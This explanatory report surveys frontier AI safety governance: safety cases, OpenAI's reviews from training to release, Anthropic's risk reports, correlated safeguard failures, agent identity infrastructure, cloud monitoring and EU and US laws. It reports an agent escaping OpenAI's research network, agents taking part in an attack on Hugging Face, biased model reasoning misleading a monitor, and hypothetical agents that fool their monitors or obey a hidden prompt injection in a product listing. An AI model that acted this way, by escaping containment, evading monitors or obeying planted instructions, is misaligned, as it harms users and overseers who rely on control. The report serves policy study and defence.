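In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the problem with a fictional company, RobotCorp. Its robots work beside people, and it wants a coding agent to write some of their software. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme, or secretly work against the people it serves, perhaps by planting a fault that makes a robot injure someone.

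Barrett and colleagues chose this danger partly because Google DeepMind had published an argument about scheming that could form part of RobotCorp's case. But RobotCorp would acquire the model without the oversight assumed in such an argument. They therefore withdrew their case's inherited justification for oversight and had to develop another for RobotCorp's own arrangements.

Being able to switch the agent off was only a partial answer. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it, and the agent may become more capable during the period that the safety case covers. RobotCorp may also have shipped the code already, and shutting down the agent would not fix a faulty robot working in a customer's factory.

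Rail and automotive standards link a supplier's safety claims to the customer's system through conditions of use. The supplier of a railway signalling component lists the conditions that its safety case depends on, and the railway must show that it meets them. A company that makes a car part before knowing which car will use it can state its assumptions about the vehicle, which the carmaker must then check.

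A model developer could likewise state that its claim about scheming holds only if a separate monitor checks every action, a person approves changes to safety-critical code, and the customer does not fine-tune the model. RobotCorp would then need evidence that it met each condition, or a different argument where it could not. For instance, a customer who received only a summary of the model's reasoning could not rely on a claim that required someone to monitor the full reasoning.

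A developer could set conditions of use so demanding that few customers would comply, then blame the customer for any accident. Still, an unrealistic written condition is easier to challenge than an unstated assumption. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from component safety cases for models, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

### OpenAI's reviews from training to release

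OpenAI published guidelines for training runs on 29 September 2026, nine days after an agent's escape from its research network led the company to pause training of its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, where a model can pick up habits from a grader's faults, and not internal or external deployment. OpenAI wants developers to check training tasks for exploits, penalise attempts to cheat, and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

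The guidelines call for a written safety argument before training starts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, several senior managers should review the argument, and each should be able to veto the run. The research leaders in charge should be accountable for the argument and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further requirements, including written dissents describing how the run could go wrong, a record of residual risks, audits and public disclosure.

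Many of these rules govern the organisation. An automatic pause and a named person in charge, for example, would address failures like the weak response to June's alert, regardless of which model was running.

On 18 November, OpenAI extended the approach to the rest of a model's life. It described four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to release, and needs a safety review before each move.

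During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment to find weaknesses. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring. Alignment and controls in the surrounding system remain important after release, when far more people can use the model in settings that OpenAI does not choose.

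A company therefore needs more confidence in a model as it removes the restrictions around it. The review before internal use is especially important because the company must predict from the model's behaviour in a sandbox how it will act with access to real systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring, then restored limited access. The staged approach kept those failures from reaching the public, but the first review had not prevented them during internal use.

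The September escape is some evidence that one layer can catch another's failure. A configuration mistake let the agent reach the internet, but Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. Stopping output on failure is a sensible default, but the 35 seconds start only after a person or program has recognised the danger.

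### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic had promised something like a safety case before 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to develop "an affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports.

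The August report is structured much like a safety case, because it numbers its claims and a critic can ask what follows if one is false. For example, if a model turned out to have strong covert capabilities, the conclusion would depend much more on the claim that monitoring and similar controls would limit the harm.

Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk after the incidents in its hacking tests, as Feakins and colleagues would want. But readers cannot use a rating of "low" to calculate how far each supporting claim could weaken before the total became unacceptable, as the payments company did with its 1 in 1,000.

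Such a calculation would also have to account for claims that fail together. For example, the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 also misled Anthropic's new monitor.

### Why three safeguards may be little better than one

Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

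Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three 5% of the time, for instance because the agent has convinced both its monitor and its human reviewer that a real server is part of an exercise. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so a separate test of each would give the same results as before. When the shared cause is absent, each fails about 5.3% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then

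0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about once in 20. Attacks succeed 50 times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of them.

The usual improvements do little when safeguards share a cause of failure. If the developer halves each safeguard's failure rate to 5% but leaves the shared cause alone, all three still fail together in one attack out of 20. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely helps, but adding one that fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons would reduce successful attacks to about one in 200.

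Testers have to attack the complete system to find a shared cause. If all the safeguards fail together 5% of the time, 60 attempts have a better than 95% chance of producing at least one such failure. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no such failure to establish that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attack they tried.

AI developers may be creating shared causes of failure as they automate more of their defences. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. A monitor trained on similar data and with similar rewards to the agent it watches may overlook the same things. By contrast, the configuration mistake behind the September escape did not impair the monitor, so the second layer could catch the failure of the first.

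Lu and Bengio recommend varied and partly independent controls for this reason. One control would be a model trained only to predict the consequences of a proposed action, with no reward for the effects its predictions have. Ordinary software would then apply fixed criteria to decide whether the action could go ahead. This might remove one cause of failure that the predictor could share with the model proposing the action, a tendency to pursue rewards. It would not prevent both models from relying on the same false information, and the paper does not report a trial of the design.

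### Who judges the case

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An airline can operate the same type of aircraft for decades, but OpenAI's Astra model changed between September and November 2026, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

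thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. A list of risks covers only those that somebody thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would strengthen any layered case, since a blocked escape is still bad news about the model.

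The developer also writes the case and decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a board committee oversight but leaves decisions on safeguards to the company's leaders. Giving several people a veto spreads the power to stop a run, but those people work for a company that gains from continuing. Outside assessors began work at OpenAI in November, although researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider their access too narrow.

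A company under pressure may write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, a practice safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has argued that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's objection still applies when a company assembles the case just before release, when changing course is hardest.

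AI tools make paper safety easier, because a model can now write a coherent argument that nobody at the company fully understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a deployment should have to show they can explain the safety case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They were able to devise tests of these abilities for RobotCorp but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

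Even an honest and well-understood case would still depend heavily on the model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI. Three concern whether training encouraged a model to subvert its safeguards, or whether it has tried to. The fourth is that people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Although this claim concerns monitoring, it holds only while the model continues to reveal its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra revealed less than its predecessor.

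OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, it suggested that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. A developer that could not show that people can still monitor its models would have to rely more on alignment or isolation, but it gives up isolation when it puts a model to work.

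## Proposals to oversee organisations, agents and computing infrastructure

A developer's safety case for its model may leave out what other companies build with the model, how customers' agents treat strangers online, and what people run on rented computers. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose also overseeing the organisations that develop and deploy AI, the companies that build systems on other firms' models, the agents themselves, and the cloud services that run them. They add societal resilience, the ability of communities to withstand and recover from harms that these measures don't prevent.

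| Gap in a claim about the model | Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, weak security, mishandled alarms | Oversight of the organisation | The largest developers and a regulator |
| Abilities that another company adds | Oversight of system providers | The few companies whose products greatly extend a model |
| Whom an agent acts for, and how to undo its mistakes | Agent infrastructure | Agent providers, websites and banks |
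| Abilities that appear only with far more computation | Oversight of cloud computing | Companies that rent out computers |
| Harm from models and people outside all these controls | Societal resilience | Governments, laboratories and essential services |

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on their spending, regardless of any one model's features. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

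The usual alternative is to count the computation used in training. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of at least $100 million. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the computation threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. The count is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to include a training run that failed and restarted, or the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If two states decided differently, one state's law could cover a model that the other's exempted.

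A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous tendency, but that would give developers a reason not to look for such tendencies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that no rule about models would address. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to restrain the company. It might also own one model that is a skilled agent but knows nothing about dangerous biology, and a weaker model that has the knowledge but cannot act on it. Each model could pass its own test, but using them together would be dangerous.

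Supporters of overseeing organisations compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. Much financial regulation applies to the bank itself, since a failure inside the bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Frontier developers are more like banks because they keep changing a model's filters, instructions and computing budget after release.

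Under such a law, a company might report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions between these reports. Nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as new. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors, or constant inspection like that at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour some form of disclosure and take no position on the rest.

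In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that outside experts, who are scarce, should spend more of their time checking whether a company follows its own policies and less of it rushing to examine each launch. He observes that Anthropic had publicly updated its safety policy at most four times, over a period in which each leading company launched more than four systems and changed many of them repeatedly.

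A review triggered by a launch can also miss a model that only the company's staff use. Korzekwa (2023) warned in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that AI could cause serious harm during development and testing. The later attack on Hugging Face supports this warning, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Brundage's other argument concerns what he calls the Volkswagen problem, after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a company wants to deceive its examiners, they cannot discover this by testing the system it gives them, so they have to interview staff and read internal documents. An AI model might also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. Interviews would not reveal that, but the model's training records and its behaviour in internal use might.

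Company policies are a less stable basis for oversight than Brundage suggests, because companies can rewrite them. The advocacy group ARI complains that over two years each of the three leading developers backed away from or circumvented its own safety commitments. An auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its promises will find nothing wrong if the company weakens them first.

One way to set rules from outside is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI. It would bind every frontier developer and enforce its own rules. A company could appeal to a supervising government agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body or the body's rules to stifle the industry. The Lawfare proposal relies on the body's internal governance and the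 supervising agency to prevent both.

Goemans and colleagues concede that oversight of organisations can turn into box-ticking. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites research by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that company routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff reviewed a security alert and let the hacking test continue. They would have satisfied a rule that only required them to review alerts. A useful rule would have to specify who can stop a test and what evidence obliges them to do so, and an inspector would have to check some real cases.

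Goemans and colleagues also worry that licences would protect established companies from new competitors. The $1 billion threshold reduces this problem by exempting small firms, although a growing company would take on all the duties at once when it crossed the threshold. A large company might try to stay below it by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few companies develop frontier AI that evasion would be obvious.

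Open-weight models are the most serious difficulty. A developer that spends less than the threshold could publish a dangerous model, and afterwards no organisation would control the copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They maintain that frontier companies would still create risks of their own and need oversight. That is a good reason to regulate those companies, but doing so would leave the open-weight problem to other measures.

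### Companies that build on someone else's model

Goemans and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are significantly more capable than the model underneath, such as some coding assistants and general-purpose agents. The model's developer may never have tested the model in such a system, so they think the system's provider is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility for safety. The provider could run its own tests for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards, using a detailed model card in which the developer explains what its earlier tests did and did not cover. Goemans and colleagues doubt that it would be feasible or useful to require frontier safety practices from providers of language-learning apps or customer-service agents, which usually add little to what their models can already do.

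Goemans and colleagues say that finding these providers among so many is challenging, and they give no procedure for it. They do single out systems optimised for coding, AI research and cybersecurity, and they suggest that model developers watch public leaderboards for agents, such as Cybench for hacking and SWE-bench for software repair.

A regulator could build on this by asking providers in those fields to report results with and without their additions. Suppose a model alone solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A product built on it that solves 33% would need no special attention, while one that solves 60% would need its own safety assessment. Both runs would have to use the same amount of computation. Otherwise, the provider would be credited with, and regulated for, a gain that anyone could get by running the model longer.

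However, leaderboards show only the systems that people choose to submit. The state-sponsored group that built an attack system around Claude in 2025 would not have submitted it to one. The developer of a hosted model may be more likely to find such a group, because it can see who uses the model heavily and for what. Neither method finds a private system built on an open-weight model.

The strongest objection is that regulators would have to search a very large and varied group of companies to find the few that matter. Limiting the rule to a few fields and to large measured gains partly answers this objection. The Knight essay recommends a lighter duty for companies that deploy AI, under which they would assess the risks of their own uses and leave systemic risks to others. That division makes sense for the customer-service agent, but it would miss a hacking product whose provider had doubled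 the model's success rate.

### Agents with names, limits and a way back

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent cannot learn from the model's system card whose agent it is, what its user has allowed it to do, or who will pay if something goes wrong. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared technical systems outside the agent to supply this information and limit the damage. They compare training a model to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras.

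The proposals describe the parts separately, but the parts could work together, for example when a dental clinic wants an agent to order gloves.

1. The clinic opens an account with an agent provider, which checks that it is a real business and keeps the details. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding. Shops learn only that a verified business stands behind the agent, unless a legal dispute requires more.
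2. The provider starts a copy of the agent for this job and gives it an ID. Attached certificates state that it may browse and pay, may spend up to £300 today, and must ask a person before buying anything except medical supplies.
3. The agent enters the shop through a channel reserved for agents. The shop checks that its ID and certificates are still valid.
4. A dishonest seller has hidden an instruction in a product listing. The agent obeys it and puts £280 of gift cards in its basket.
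5. An oversight layer, which combines a monitor with a way for someone to intervene, notices that gift cards are not medical supplies and asks the office manager. She has approved forty requests that morning and approves this one too.
6. That afternoon she sees the mistake and sends the shop an incident report with the agent's ID. The shop finds that the same listing has fooled other agents, so it closes the agent channel while it removes the listing. Human customers go on shopping.
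7. The shop cancels the gift cards and the clinic's bank reverses the payment.

If the clinic had given the agent the manager's password, the shop's records would show that she bought the cards herself. The ID and the recorded approval show what actually happened. Chan and colleagues leave it to the law to determine who bears the loss if the seller has already spent the cards.

The purchase also shows how weak human approval can be. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The manager will see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post for the US standards institute NIST, discusses this problem. NIST warns that people who face constant requests may approve them by reflex, according to a Japanese account of the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.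 One alternative the account describes is a "flight plan", a range of actions that a person approves in advance and that the agent cannot leave. For the clinic, this would mean blocking gift cards outright.

Limiting agents' access has some experimental support, because closing off shortcuts sharply reduced hacking in Thaman's benchmark. But the researcher knew where those shortcuts were, while a company deploying an agent has to guess which access the agent might misuse.

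### What exists so far

Much of this work extends existing login systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by South and colleagues to add agent-specific credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two common standards for giving one online service limited access to another. The proposal would also turn permissions written in ordinary language into settings that an auditor can check.

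NIST asked for views on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October it set out ten design principles in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST is still looking for baseline requirements, including how to tell agents from people and how to establish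 that someone has delegated a task.

Companies have started to build similar controls. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes a platform that combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone have tested an agent that reads contracts and turns them into rules for network access. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports Vodafone's claim that the agent does within a day what typically takes an engineer several weeks. As safeguards, the companies do a trial run before any rule takes effect, require a person to approve high-risk changes, introduce rules gradually and feed the system conflicting data to expose errors. Vodafone's figure measures speed, but it is little help in judging how many bad rules the safeguards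 stop.

Some agent actions can already be reversed. Banks can void fraudulent payments, and a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update says that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. Other harms, such as a leaked medical record or an injury caused by a robot, cannot be undone.

### Why agent infrastructure could disappoint

Criminals have no reason to register their agents. In the 2026 incidents, agents used exposed login details and invented false identities, and a voluntary ID scheme would not have stopped them. Shops could refuse agents without IDs, but an agent that passes for a human could still use the site as a human customer would. Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs, the usual tests for telling people from machines, as unreliable. Login details that expire quickly, or that work only for their original holder, would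 help more directly, because they would be much less useful to an agent that found them online.

Unreliable certification can be worse than none. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose their methods. They also accept that some claims, such as a guarantee about an agent's future behaviour, may be impossible to verify.

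Identity records endanger privacy because they could expose whistleblowers, or help an attacker pick out an agent that controls a lot of money and learn which websites it visits. Chan and colleagues would therefore not require identity binding for every use, and would let only authorised parties see who is behind an agent.

Easy reversals can also make people careless. If the bank always refunds the clinic, the clinic has less reason to supervise its agent, and the provider has less reason to improve it. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer pay part of each loss.

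A poor standard may be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. The internet's main routing system lets any network claim that it can deliver traffic to another. In 2008 an internet provider tried to block YouTube in Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version, partly because each gains little until many others switch. A poor standard for agent IDs could also be hard to replace, and a dominant company might refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs. Oversight layers and reversals avoid most of this problem, because a company can benefit from them even if no other company adopts them.

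### Watching for misuse in the cloud

Someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one escapes its developer's monitoring, but may still have to rent computers to run it at scale. Cloud companies could then see activity that the developer cannot. Goemans and colleagues discuss three methods, all aimed mainly at people who make a model more dangerous by running it for longer.

A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, as banks do. It could use automated classifiers to look for signs of specific kinds of misuse, such as work on a pathogen, and keep records for inspection only when a classifier gives a very high probability of misuse. It could also look for unusual patterns of computation without reading any content.

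Each method would produce many false alarms if a company relied on it alone. Suppose ten of a million customers are planning an attack. A classifier that flags nine of the ten attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent customers. Suppose the company then investigates only flagged customers who also show an unusual surge in computation, which appears in 80% of attackers and 1% of others. That leaves about seven attackers and 100 innocent customers. If identity checks then clear nine in ten of the innocent customers, about 17 suspects remain, including the seven attackers, and an inspector could reasonably examine that many accounts.

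Goemans and colleagues also think the methods are most promising in combination. But the calculation assumes that the signals are independent among innocent customers. Security researchers write about attacks and use a lot of computation, so they would trigger both signals. The three checks would also miss about three of the ten attackers.

The surge may be too small to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's simulated company network cost $168, and a cloud company could not treat spending of that size as suspicious. The method would work better for attacks that need sustained computation on a much larger scale. Goemans and colleagues are unsure how many of those attacks will still stand out as ordinary use grows.

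They concede several other obstacles. Critics have judged customer identification incompatible with some privacy rules. Content is easier to check when the cloud company supplies the model than when a customer rents bare hardware and runs a private one. Checking private workloads might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data even from the company that owns the machine. Content monitoring adds significant cost. An attacker could also divide the work among several cloud companies unless those companies shared information. Nobody has yet studied the commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth.

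Governments have done more about stolen access, a related problem. In September 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidance on the digital tokens that prove who may use a cloud service. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), cloud companies are responsible for protecting the keys that sign these tokens, customers must review their own permissions, and both must cooperate to revoke stolen access and investigate incidents. The guidance cites an attack in which foreign actors used forged tokens to take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Following the guidance would make it harder for an agent to use someone else's account, but it contains no recommendation that cloud companies find out what their own customers are doing.

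### Preparing for the harm that gets through

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may escape every control described so far. Societal resilience measures target the later steps that turn an AI's output into damage. For example, a pathogen design is harmless until someone makes it, so companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. This screening works the same way whether the customer used a frontier model, an open model or a textbook.

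The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from companies with robust screening. The rule does not directly bind criminals, who are unlikely to hold federal grants. It may still give suppliers a commercial reason to screen every order, although an attacker could look for a supplier that does not.

Other measures require knowledge that AI companies lack. The UK AI Security Institute's resilience programme studies how people use AI in practice, including whether autonomous agents could destabilise financial markets. The Knight essay points to the effort against child abuse images, in which institutions with different expertise share infrastructure, and recommends a similar division of labour for AI. Banks, hospitals and technical standards bodies would then help decide where a safeguard belongs.

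Resilience is limited because some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic, cannot be reversed in the way that a bank can refund money lost to fraud. Defences can also take years to build, while open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect defenders to need frontier models, so the safety of those models would matter even to a strategy that starts from the harm rather than the model.

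### The case for concentrating on the model

A sceptic can accept that model-level claims are incomplete and still think these proposals are a poor use of effort. Few companies build frontier models (Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten in the United States), and an improvement to one model reaches all its customers at once. If a regulator with 40 specialists and five developers to oversee moved half its specialists to examine 200 system providers, the number of specialists per developer would fall from eight to four, and each transferred specialist would have ten companies to understand. The regulator may end up with weaker evidence overall.

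Training computation also has advantages as a basis for regulation. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that, for a given type of model, training computation is strongly correlated with capability and relatively easy to measure. A high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that because larger models need scarce chips and energy, governments can see who is building them and roughly predict what they will do. Reasoning models have weakened the link between training computation and capability, but none of the proposed alternatives allows comparable forecasts.

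Enforcement is also a problem. Koonin (2026), at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that regulating the use of AI within a country is broadly feasible, but that regulating its development at the global frontier poses a verification problem unlike those of earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. If he is right, a regulator that cannot verify how a company trains a model may also be unable to verify what the company says about its internal conduct. Regulating uses instead can be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan calculate that under HB 1709, a Texas bill considered in 2025, a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

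Goemans and colleagues accept that many of their alternatives are not ready, but argue that waiting until model-level governance has clearly failed would leave governments with nothing prepared. This is a good argument for research and trials, but a weaker one for imposing all the measures now. It also doesn't show that spending a given sum on cloud monitoring would prevent more harm than spending it on longer and more realistic tests of models.

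Better evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have given OpenAI's on-call staff clearer authority to stop a test or removed working passwords from the internet. A company can correct such faults now, at modest cost, by making clear who is responsible for alarms and using credentials that expire. Cloud monitoring, by contrast, would intrude on many innocent customers and need several companies to cooperate, so governments should want evidence from a trial before they require it.

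## What laws and voluntary agreements now attach to

Legislators have so far adopted only a few of these ideas. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, which mostly regulate the companies that develop models. Developers generally have to explain how they manage the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The laws differ in which developers they cover and who may check what those developers say.

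| Law | In force | Duties attach to | What the developer must do | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Each model, with extra duties if it poses systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can demand documents, run its own tests and seek corrections |
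| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with extra duties for those with high revenue | Publish transparency reports and, if large, a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | State officials receive the reports, and the Attorney General can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the Attorney General |
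| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Independent auditors |

### Models on the European market

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to each general-purpose model that a company puts on the European market. The developer must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The developer has further duties if the model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these as testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. These further duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's parameters under an open licence. Other parts of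 the Act regulate AI systems by their use, such as sorting job applications.

A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have done. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that signing creates a presumption of compliance. The Code specifies the stages at which a developer must disclose something, but the developer decides what is relevant and how to describe it. Developers also set their own criteria for accepting a risk, though they must justify them.

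One of her examples comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 such tasks, refuses 30 and fails the other 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious method and disclosed it, but did not have to present it as a choice.

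Martino Lena wants the Commission's AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements, and to have developers explain their decision at each one. Officials could then compare companies without telling them what to decide, but would still need a way to check whether the reported results were true.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. So far the Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by October was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

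The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a duty to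 report does little until the company knows its agents were involved.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company only tests or uses internally. Some lawyers argue that it applies only once a model is on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

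On that reading, the duties begin when containment fails, which is too late for a developer to assess the risk of the test. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. They expected formal investigations to open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

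### California's first year

California's SB 53 applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a detailed safety framework, as MultiState (2025) reports. The law therefore combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies, which is a simple form of entity-based regulation.

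Before releasing a model, the developer publishes a transparency report. It covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use, how the company assesses and addresses catastrophic risk, and whether an independent third party reviewed that work (CalMatters, 2025). A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risk. A company could comply by stating truthfully that no third party had reviewed its work.

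California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A large developer must also follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability. But the developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

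SB 53 addresses internal deployment more clearly than the EU's rules do. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. This gives the state information about models that may never be released to the public, although the company again writes the summary.

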